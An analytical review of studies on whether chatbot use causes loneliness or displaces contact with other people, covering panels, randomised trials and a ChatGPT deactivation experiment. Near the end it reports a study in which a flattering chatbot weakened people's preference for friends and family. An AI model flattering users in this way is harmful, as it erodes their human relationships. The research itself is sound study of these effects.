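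This method can give badly wrong results when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose some people are lonely for most of their lives, and lonely people use chatbots more, but neither affects the other. Each answer also varies a little by chance, because of a bad week or a carelessly ticked box. A woman's first loneliness score is then an imperfect measure of how lonely she usually is, and her chatbot use provides a little more information. Her use therefore helps predict her next loneliness score without affecting it. If lasting differences and chance variation contribute equally to every answer, b and d both equal one third. A researcher would wrongly conclude that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

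The solution is to compare people with themselves. Researchers estimate each person's usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness and look only at departures from them. Suppose a man usually talks to a chatbot once a week and rates his loneliness at 3 out of 7. In spring he starts talking to it four times a week, and in summer he rates his loneliness at 4. His case is evidence that use leads to loneliness. A woman who talks to a chatbot daily and rates her loneliness at 6 in every survey provides no such evidence, because neither her use nor her loneliness changed. Researchers need at least three surveys, because with only two they can't both separate a person's usual level from a passing change and see which change came first.

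Even then, something else may have changed, such as the man's health. The time between surveys matters too. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. In surveys where people's internet use was more troublesome than usual for them, they were also lonelier than usual. But neither predicted the other 6 or 12 months later. If loneliness and chatbot use affect each other within days, surveys half a year apart will mostly show them rising together.

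### Four surveys in a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, Folk and Dunn asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, and between 26 and 30 percent had done so. Social purposes included conversation, company and advice on life decisions, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user.

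They measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed:

| Question | Emotional isolation (a single question) | Social connection (a broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did people who used chatbots more become lonelier four months later? | Yes | No significant change |

Loneliness therefore predicted chatbot use on both measures, while chatbot use predicted loneliness on only one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn suggests that a feeling of isolation can change within months, whereas social connection is closer to a person's stable self-image. Her explanation is plausible, but broader measures are usually less noisy than single questions, so a sceptic could reasonably give more weight to the broader measure, which showed no significant change. Folk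 and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, which makes chance findings more likely.

The researchers also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people who had experienced these events did not go on to use chatbots more, so a breakup is unlikely to explain why use and isolation rose together. A gradually weakening friendship or a period of depression would be harder to rule out.

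Neither measure tracks time spent with other people. Someone can feel more isolated while seeing friends as often as before. The four-country panel is reasonable evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, but it provides little evidence about whether they see other people less.

### Time with people in the Character.AI panel

Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users in the follow-up survey to estimate how long they had spent with other people in person, including family and coworkers, on an average day in the past week. The six possible answers ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours.

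The researchers compared these answers with three measures of engagement. Intensity combined daily time on Character.AI with attitudes such as pride in using it. Companionship use depended on whether people, in their own words, described their chatbots as companions. Self-disclosure was how readily people confided in their chatbots. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less in-person time more engaged users had.

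| Measure of engagement | All 439 people who returned | The 331 who still used chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.11 |

If answers about time with people varied as much as answers about time with chatbots, −0.17 would be about a quarter of a step on the six-point scale, or roughly 15 minutes a day where the steps are an hour wide. That would be a substantial loss if chatbots caused it. But it can't be read as the number of minutes with people lost per minute with a chatbot, because the intensity measure includes attitudes as well as minutes.

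People who spent more time with others also had higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.14 to 0.15. Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect link between engagement and wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is about 0.03 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale for someone one standard deviation more engaged than average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains why engaged users had lower wellbeing, but their estimates don't support "mainly". The part of the link that contact doesn't explain is −0.05 to −0.06, more than twice as large as the part it does explain, although the unexplained part could be due to chance.

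The main weakness is that the researchers asked about in-person time only at follow-up, so the panel can't show whether contact fell. They adjusted this part of the analysis for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but not for wellbeing in the first survey. Someone who was already depressed at that point might be seeing fewer people and talking more to chatbots a year later.

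In the panel, people who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to do so a year later (0.43) and to use them more for company (0.32). But engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link to wellbeing in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced follow-up engagement with weighted blends of engagement from the two surveys. The link with later wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would expect this if unhappy people were simply using chatbots more at the time, or if chatbots did harm that faded quickly.

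### Who left the panel and who quit chatbots

Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 62.9 percent did not complete the second, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. About 60 percent of the original group had become inactive, and roughly nine in ten of those still active took part.

People who returned for the second survey had used chatbots less intensively, had lower wellbeing and were more often single than those who didn't, so simple comparisons between the surveys are misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but some of that apparent fall comes from happier people dropping out.

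Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to adjust for the kinds of people who dropped out. They used each person's answers in the first survey and the number of tasks that person had completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. They then added a term based on that chance to their other models.

The correction is most reliable when it uses a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The number of completed tasks is meant to be that variable, but it may be unsuitable because someone who spends all day filling in online surveys probably has less company. Among people who did return, those with a lower estimated chance of returning reported more time with others, which may be a sign of this problem.

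Another 108 people returned but had quit using Character.AI, and the researchers scored them zero on all three measures of engagement. A man who quit because he had met a partner would appear in the data as someone with no chatbot and plenty of company. He would strengthen the link even though a chatbot had never displaced anyone in his life. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the quitters. As the table shows, the link with intensity barely changed, while the links with the other two measures shrank by about a quarter but remained statistically significant.

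The paper also describes these people inconsistently, in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as having stopped using chatbots altogether. Anyone who had moved to ChatGPT should not have scored zero.

### Users with few close friends

The same team had earlier looked more directly at who turns to chatbots for company. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

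When asked for their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8 percent of users chose companionship. People with smaller circles of close friends and relatives were more likely to choose it, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation in circle size, and they also confided more in chatbots. This gives only modest support to the idea that companion use follows from a lack of human contact. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use chatbots mainly for company, and in the chat histories, the share of conversations about companionship was not clearly related to the size of people's social circles.

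People who used chatbots mainly for company scored about half a point lower on the seven-point wellbeing scale than other users who were equally engaged. The estimated gap was about 0.2 points in a model that included the size of people's social circles but not the intensity of their use. Part of the gap may therefore reflect having fewer friends rather than an effect of the chatbot.

If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, the gap should have been smaller, or even reversed, among people with few friends. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this. They also did not find that companion use was linked to worse outcomes among isolated people than among others.

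In their results, chatbot use one standard deviation more intense was associated with wellbeing about 0.25 points higher for people with an average social circle. The figure was 0.36 for people with a small circle and 0.14 for those with a large one. These estimates contradict Stanford HAI's summary, which linked intense use to lower wellbeing among people with small social networks. Among people who used chatbots mainly for company, more intense use was not associated with higher or lower wellbeing.

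Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The same numbers fit the supplement view, since the gain in wellbeing associated with heavy use was largest among people with few friends. Enthusiasm could also explain some of the result, because people who are proud of a hobby may be more cheerful.

Two other studies also found little sign that more use means more loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while the size of people's social networks and their neuroticism did. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. The speaker may have helped, or people who were coping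 better may have used it more.

### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared Replika users with their earlier selves over a longer period. A team led from Aalto University in Finland searched Reddit for people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", then collected everything they had posted on the site in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

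The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand. The three comparison groups came from forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and forums about films and cute animals. The researchers then subtracted each comparison group's change from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups.

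Software estimated the share of posts that sounded lonely. After the first Replika post, that share rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share of posts with signs of suicidal thinking rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

The method can't remove the effects of other events around the time people joined. One user wrote of losing friends, living on a fixed income and struggling with loneliness, and asked whether Replika could help. This person's loss of company came first and might have led to lonelier posts with or without a chatbot. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees had often turned to companions after a bereavement or breakup, or when lonely.

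People who start at a low point often recover, so we might expect them to express less loneliness in their posts over the following year. They expressed more, which is some reason to suspect harm. But the year after the first post may include the worst of the crisis that led them to Replika, and they may have been using the app for months before they posted about it. Joining a forum about AI companions also gives people a new reason to write about loneliness and relationships, which could raise the count even if they felt no worse.

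In the university's statement, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says of companion users, "Over time, people stop reaching out." The Reddit data can't show this because they don't measure offline contact. Online, Replika users replied to others less, relative to how often they started discussions, than people in the ChatGPT and voice-assistant groups, but there was no clear change compared with people who posted about neither. The claim of withdrawal rests mainly on interviews with 18 people, many of whom the team found through companion forums. Their accounts show that some users do withdraw, but not how many, or whether they would have withdrawn anyway.

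### Whether loneliness and chatbots feed each other

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots reduce contact. Support for the first claim comes from both measures in the four-country panel, the survey of people's social circles and the reasons Replika users gave for starting. The second claim depends mostly on the Character.AI panel, where nobody knows how much time participants had spent with others a year earlier. None of these studies measured the same people's contact before and after they took up a chatbot.

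Like time spent socialising, spoken conversation was already declining before ChatGPT. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded snippets of sound. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28 percent in total. Some of that conversation moved to text messages.

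Selection and displacement could also work together. Stanford HAI warns of a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to chatbots, see even less of others and become lonelier. Its severity would depend on the product of the two effects. If a one-point rise in loneliness increased chatbot use by 0.1 points, and a one-point rise in use increased loneliness by 0.1 points, going round the circle once would add only 0.01 points to the original one-point rise in loneliness.

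Folk and Dunn found effects in both directions between social use of chatbots and isolation, which they measured with a single question. Average social use did not change significantly over the year, so there was no sign that the two were reinforcing each other across the whole group. Both effects could still be strong in a few people without noticeably changing the average.

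## What happens when people are given a chatbot for company

It is hard to tell from panel studies whether chatbot use or reduced contact with other people came first, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. In four trials, researchers assigned chatbots, or types of chatbot, at random and followed people for two to four weeks. None showed that a chatbot significantly reduced contact with other people, but none was well suited to detecting such an effect.

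Much depends on what the comparison group did. In two of the trials, everyone had a chatbot, and only its manner and the topics of conversation differed. In the other two, some people played word games, kept a journal or texted another person instead of using a chatbot.

### Comparing one chatbot with another

Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three ways of talking and one of three kinds of topic, which made nine groups. Some people typed, some spoke to a voice with a professional manner, and some spoke to a more expressive voice. The topic was either whatever they liked, a personal subject such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how historical events shaped technology.

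How people talked to the chatbot and what kind of topic they discussed made no significant difference to how lonely they were after four weeks or how much they socialised. But people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and socialised less.

Only the first of these results is randomised, because people were randomly assigned to type or speak but chose how long to keep going. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which accounts for those who were already isolated but not for a man whose flatmate moves out in the second week, leaving him with quieter evenings and more time for ChatGPT. The links were also small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising.

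In a first draft from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who spoke to the chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed. That comparison adjusted for time spent, but the assignment itself had affected that time. People typed for 4.4 minutes a day but spoke to the expressive voice for 6.2. The adjustment therefore compares a typical person who speaks for six minutes with someone who types for just as long and is unusually keen for their group. This undoes the randomisation, so the later finding of no significant effect is the better guide.

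Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. We would expect this if chatbots comforted people and displaced some of their company, but Fang and colleagues point out that a change of season might also produce it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one changes how much people socialise. If every version of ChatGPT had reduced people's time with friends by the same half hour a week, the nine groups would still have looked alike.

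### A chatbot that tries to be a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. They recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that made replies warmer, and added or subtracted it at different strengths. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. This gave finer control than written instructions, and users could not easily change the chatbot's manner through conversation. On the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, so ordinary chatbots already lean towards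 friendliness.

Kirk and colleagues measured social health with a score that combined loneliness and social connectedness. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with a relationship-avoiding one, with a 95 percent range from −0.02 to 0.10. Any social harm from the relationship-seeking behavior was therefore probably smaller than 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny.

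The friendlier chatbots made people more attached than the colder ones did. On 100-point scales, their users were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their appeal faded, however, as people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment peaked when friendliness was set to a moderate strength of about 0.5, and the most effusive chatbot put some people off.

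Attachment grew while enjoyment fell in 23 percent of participants. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used it. They suggest that the danger for most people is that chatbots will displace healthier activities. Their results make this a reasonable worry, because people who want more of a chatbot may later spend more time with it. But they did not measure what people gave up, and everyone followed the same schedule.

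The topic of conversation made a small difference. People assigned to discuss their emotions and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who debated government policy. The first group was no worse off than 1,506 others who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues describe the result as a possible opportunity cost rather than direct harm. The comparison with the 1,506 was not randomised, and neither result concerns time with other people.

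### Replika or a crossword

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a study at Princeton University, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or, as a comparison group, to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and on average they did their task on 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

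The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by asking people how they felt about their friendships, family relationships and the things they did with others. The groups also did not differ in how much they thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

Word games are a good comparison for testing the effects of company, because both groups spent ten minutes alone typing on a screen. But the trial can't measure the effect of lost time, because if each task took ten minutes from a chat with a housemate, both groups would lose the same amount of contact. It could only show whether Replika affected people's social lives in ways that Wordle did not, such as by satisfying their wish for company.

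The evidence is slightly against the idea that chatbots replace human contact. After one week, people in the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale), and the gap was similar after two weeks. If the chatbot had satisfied their need for company, we would expect them to report less desire for it. But the gap had disappeared by day 21, and people who want company don't always seek it. The higher scores could mean that the chatbot encouraged people to go out, or only that it left them unsatisfied.

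### Seeing the chatbot as humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano also looked at how humanlike people found Replika, for example whether they believed it was conscious or could feel love. People who wanted more company on the first day tended to see it as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), while lonelier people did not (0.03). Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.52).

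The researchers conclude that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is key to how it affects human relationships, and suggest that this may be cause for concern. Their own results are more reassuring, since people who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly thought it had helped their relationships (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71). These people's social health scores were neither better nor worse than other people's.

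The proposed chain of causes is also uncertain, because the trial did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People who enjoy Replika may be more inclined to say both that it has feelings and that it benefits them. The same correlation also appeared, though weaker (0.33), in the word-game group, where attributing a mind to the game is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships.

A smaller study compared extra chatbot use with people's normal habits, which comes closer to testing whether chatbots take time from other activities. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, the first group became more attached to the AI but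 not dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more. The study was exploratory, and liking company more doesn't necessarily mean they spent more time with others.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

Of the four trials, only the one by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 2026) compared a chatbot with a person. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Sam's instructions were to listen, show empathy and be a supportive friend.

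Loneliness fell by around 9 percent among students who texted a peer and by around 2 percent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the first reduction was statistically significant. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, improved students' moods immediately afterward more than journaling did, but this did not lead to less loneliness over the two weeks. De Freitas and colleagues had found that a chatbot reduced loneliness as much as a stranger did over 15 minutes, so the advantage of talking to a person may take longer to appear.

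Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so kinder messages do not explain the benefit of a human partner. Students, however, expressed more empathy towards a person than towards Sam. In a University of British Columbia news release, Li suggests that caring for someone else is part of what makes people less lonely. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. Another possible reason is that a fellow student can save a seat in a lecture or mention a party.

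A simpler possible explanation is that the paired students knew they were texting a real person nearby whom they might see again. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that they had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand. A third of them exchanged contact details at the end, so for some the trial may have led to a lasting acquaintance.

The main outcome was loneliness, so the trial doesn't show whether Sam reduced the students' contact with anyone. It does suggest that a student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses a reduction in loneliness of about 7 percentage points. Texting Sam instead of writing a journal has no such disadvantage. The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful, and that chatbots might be more useful to isolated people, such as some older adults. Most of these students were not very lonely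 at the start, and they had plenty of company available on campus.

### What a null result can exclude

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the trial was too small to detect it. The margin of error shows which is more likely. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it ran from −0.02 to 0.10, which rules out all but very small harms from a friendlier chatbot.

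*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* is a review that pools trials of chatbots and robots. Its estimate for loneliness comes from three trials with 190 people in total. The estimated effect is a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the range runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. That range includes both a very large benefit and serious harm, so the result isn't evidence that chatbots make no difference to older people.

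The Princeton trial is in between. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With about 78 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. In the Character.AI panel, 0.17 standard deviations corresponded to roughly 15 minutes a day with other people, so 0.45 would correspond to about 40 minutes, four times as long as the task. Even if they had measured time with others directly, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed any loss much smaller than 40 minutes a day.

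By the same rough conversion, a study would need about 1,200 people in each group to detect a loss of ten minutes of socialising a day. If chatbot time replaced each leisure activity in proportion to the time people spend on it, ten minutes with a chatbot would reduce socialising by only about 1.1 minutes, and detecting that would take about 100,000 people in each group. Measuring everyone's social contact beforehand would lower both numbers, but the second would still be impractically large.

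Fréget, Reshef and Senik found that chatbots made people lonelier, apparently in a far larger trial. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults that seems to be theirs. A sample that size can reveal an average change too small for people to notice in their own lives. Their result is also a reason not to treat the smaller trials as proof that chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

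### Two or three hours in a month

In all four trials, people used the chatbots very little.

| Trial | Length | Approximate chatbot use in total | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2.5 hours | Other ways of using ChatGPT |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1.7 to 3.3 hours | Colder or warmer versions of the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 3.3 hours or more | Word games |
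| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | 110 to 140 messages | Texting a student, or a journal |

Someone who spends two hours a day with a companion chatbot would take at most two days to match the total use in any trial that reported it in hours. The trials therefore provide evidence about adding a short daily conversation to an ordinary life, but little about heavy use. None of them would have detected harm that begins only when a chatbot takes up whole evenings.

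The sessions also differed from the situations in which displacement is most likely, such as when someone has had a bad day and could ring her sister but opens the app instead. A participant can do a ten-minute task on the train or before bed, when nobody else is available, so telling people to chat every day adds chatbot use without necessarily replacing any of those calls.

Few participants were attached to a companion chatbot beforehand. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72 percent had never used one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third had used some form of AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. In a survey four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22 percent of respondents from the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62 percent of those from the word-game group who had kept playing. This is good evidence that many people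 can try Replika without getting hooked. But the minority who keep using it may be the people most likely to withdraw from others.

An average can hide such people. If one participant in 25 lost half a standard deviation of social health and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is at the edge of Kirk and colleagues' range. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 most vulnerable Replika users, who had lower self-esteem and more mental health problems, with the other 47. The vulnerable group did not report larger effects on their social lives, but with so few people, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

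None of the four trials recorded how many minutes people spent with others each day. Most relied on questionnaires about loneliness, friendships and support, and those answers may change slowly. A woman who sees her three friends for an hour less each week can truthfully report the same number of friends and the same satisfaction with them. Experiments with imagined chatbots are even further from a test of displacement. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which students only predicted how connected they would feel, so nobody's actual contact could change.

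Longer trials could find effects, in either direction, that take more than a month to appear. HomeNet's declines appeared after one to two years. PsyPost describes a study in which people who used Replika for five months were less lonely than a comparison group with access to counselling and health education. The Replika users followed a structured plan of conversations and psychological assessments, which most users would not do on their own, and their loneliness scores don't show whether they saw more of other people.

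Researchers could get closer to an answer by offering a random half of the people on a waiting list free access to a companion chatbot, letting them use it as they pleased, and collecting time diaries from everyone for a year. People on the list would already want a companion, and the comparison group would go on with their normal lives instead of playing word games. Researchers could also take chatbots away from people who already use them, as Zhao and colleagues did, because these people have habits that a few weeks of assigned conversations cannot create.

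## Whether asking a chatbot replaces asking a person

People ask ChatGPT practical questions far more often than they talk to it about their feelings, and they used to ask colleagues, parents and friends some of those questions. Asking a chatbot for advice could therefore reduce human contact even among people who would never use one for company, and trials of companion chatbots would not have detected that reduction.

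### What comes with a question

When a new employee asks the man at the next desk how to claim expenses, they probably also greet each other and joke about the form, and she ends up owing him a small favour. A week later he feels free to ask her for help with a slide. If she asks a chatbot instead, both conversations may never happen.

Owing a favour is also one reason people hesitate to ask for help. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the "help-seeker's dilemma". Asking a colleague brings an answer, but the asker has to admit to not knowing, takes up someone's time and may feel indebted. Asking a chatbot avoids these problems. In one study the paper cites, getting help from AI rather than colleagues left people feeling less indebted, which led them to seek more help from AI. Feeling less indebted is a relief for the asker, but owing someone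 a favour is also a reason to talk to them again.

Constant requests for help can exhaust the colleagues who get asked most, so fewer questions can be good for them. Someone who is interrupted less may also be better company at lunch. Overall contact falls only if people don't find other reasons to talk.

### Two weeks without AI

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct test so far. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. All participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had had an account for at least a month. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of them.

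Participants answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks. They also reported each day how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Significant |
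| Social support | +0.10 | Significant |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Significant |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Just missed significance |
| Number of interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Significant |
| Time socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | Missed significance (p = 0.077) |
| Time working, from daily reports | −0.05 | Could easily be chance |

The effect on loneliness is small. A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

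Two weeks after the ban ended, 442 participants answered another survey, and loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group. This doesn't necessarily mean the effect had grown, because fewer people answered and the researchers calculated the difference differently. People in the two-week group also reported using AI less than the others did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. If the two-week group had gone back to its old use, something else must have kept loneliness down. Perhaps people who began asking friends or relatives for help during the ban continued to do so.

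### Other ways to get the same result

Participants knew how long they had given up AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. After two weeks without a useful tool, people may want to believe the effort was worthwhile. Mood and well-being scores did not change, which is some evidence against this, because people exaggerating the benefits would probably have reported feeling happier too. But the daily questions about socialising may have led some participants to guess what the researchers were looking for.

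Another concern is that more people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent, against 14 percent). If its least lonely members left, the group would look lonelier than it was. For dropout to explain the whole difference in loneliness, the extra 12 percent who left would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That is a lot in two weeks, so dropout probably explains at most part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues also got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout.

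On the other hand, the experiment may understate the effect of giving up AI, because about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks used AI at some point during them. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the results don't favor its product.

The evidence on time spent socialising is weaker than the evidence on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues state in their summary that this time rose significantly, but the average increase over the two weeks was not significant. The gap between the groups did widen significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the two weeks. We would expect a widening gap if people need time to arrange to see one another. It could also appear if participants who were enjoying the break kept filling in the daily reports while others stopped.

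### Minutes or occasions

People who gave up ChatGPT reported more contact with people and no clear change in working time. On the efficiency view, ChatGPT saves time, so giving it up should have made their work take longer and left them less time for friends. They may have got less done in the same hours, but they didn't make up for it by seeing less of other people.

The number of minutes people spent with AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. This also fits poorly with the idea that each minute with a chatbot is a minute away from people, because the heaviest daily users should then have gained most from stopping. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

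This fits the idea that people gradually stop asking one another for help. Someone who has just discovered ChatGPT may still ask her brother which laptop to buy, but after two years she may no longer think of asking him. If so, the change seems at least partly reversible. In South Africa, by contrast, children who cut back on television did not return to what they had given up to watch it.

However, the contrast between minutes and account age is less clear than it looks. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a real link with minutes. The margin of error is also wide enough that the true link with minutes could be nearly as strong as the estimated link with account age. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways. For example, more of them may work from home.

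Participants' explanations support both accounts. Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed and used software to sort the answers by theme. About 42 percent described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. In 7.7 percent of answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. That is only about 20 people, even if everyone who finished the two weeks answered. Slightly more, 9.2 percent, mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.

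The researchers also tested whether changes halfway through the experiment could explain the drop in loneliness at the end. More time socialising and greater satisfaction with social contact each explained part of the drop, and satisfaction explained about twice as much as time did. But the researchers did not assign either factor at random, so people who felt less lonely for some other reason might have enjoyed company more and sought it out.

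### The hour that Facebook took

An earlier experiment with Facebook shows more clearly what people do with freed time. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had randomly chosen users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. Their total online activity fell, and they spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Their well-being rose, but they knew less about the news.

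The Facebook result is easy to explain by the time Facebook took up, because an hour a day is a lot. People who quit spent some of that hour watching television, which did not add to human contact. Facebook also connects people, so those who left it gave up one kind of contact and gained another. People who stop using ChatGPT lose a source of answers but no contact with friends.

A rough calculation suggests how the two experiments might differ. Giving up 30 minutes of ChatGPT a day would add about 3.4 minutes of socialising if people divided the freed time like the rest of their leisure. The estimated increase among the ChatGPT users was 0.13 standard deviations, or about 11 minutes if time with people varied as much as it appeared to in the Character.AI panel. If both figures are right, people gained more social time than the freed minutes alone would predict. That would be expected if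 they had started asking one another for help again. But the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 24 minutes, so the freed time alone could still explain the increase.

Well-being also rose in the Facebook experiment but not in the ChatGPT one. That may be because Facebook takes more time or because it affects people in other ways, such as by exposing them to political arguments before an election.

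### Personal advice from a chatbot that agrees

People sometimes ask a question as much for sympathy as for information. In the first of five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate the support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from a person, but practical advice about equally from both. By the principle of functional equivalence, chatbots should therefore displace people first as a source of practical advice.

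A flattering chatbot can also compete with friends and family as a source of emotional support. In a second study, 391 people discussed their situation with a chatbot that either agreed with them or stayed neutral. They rated the agreeable one no higher for practical help, but much higher for emotional support and for making them feel good about themselves, which is mainly what people said they wanted from friends and family. In the other studies, a flattering chatbot also made human contact seem more effortful and less satisfying.

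In the three-week trial, people with a chatbot had twelve conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, they rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to people close to them. People still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also felt almost as well understood by it as by people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. In the researchers' analysis, this smaller gap in feeling understood accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction.

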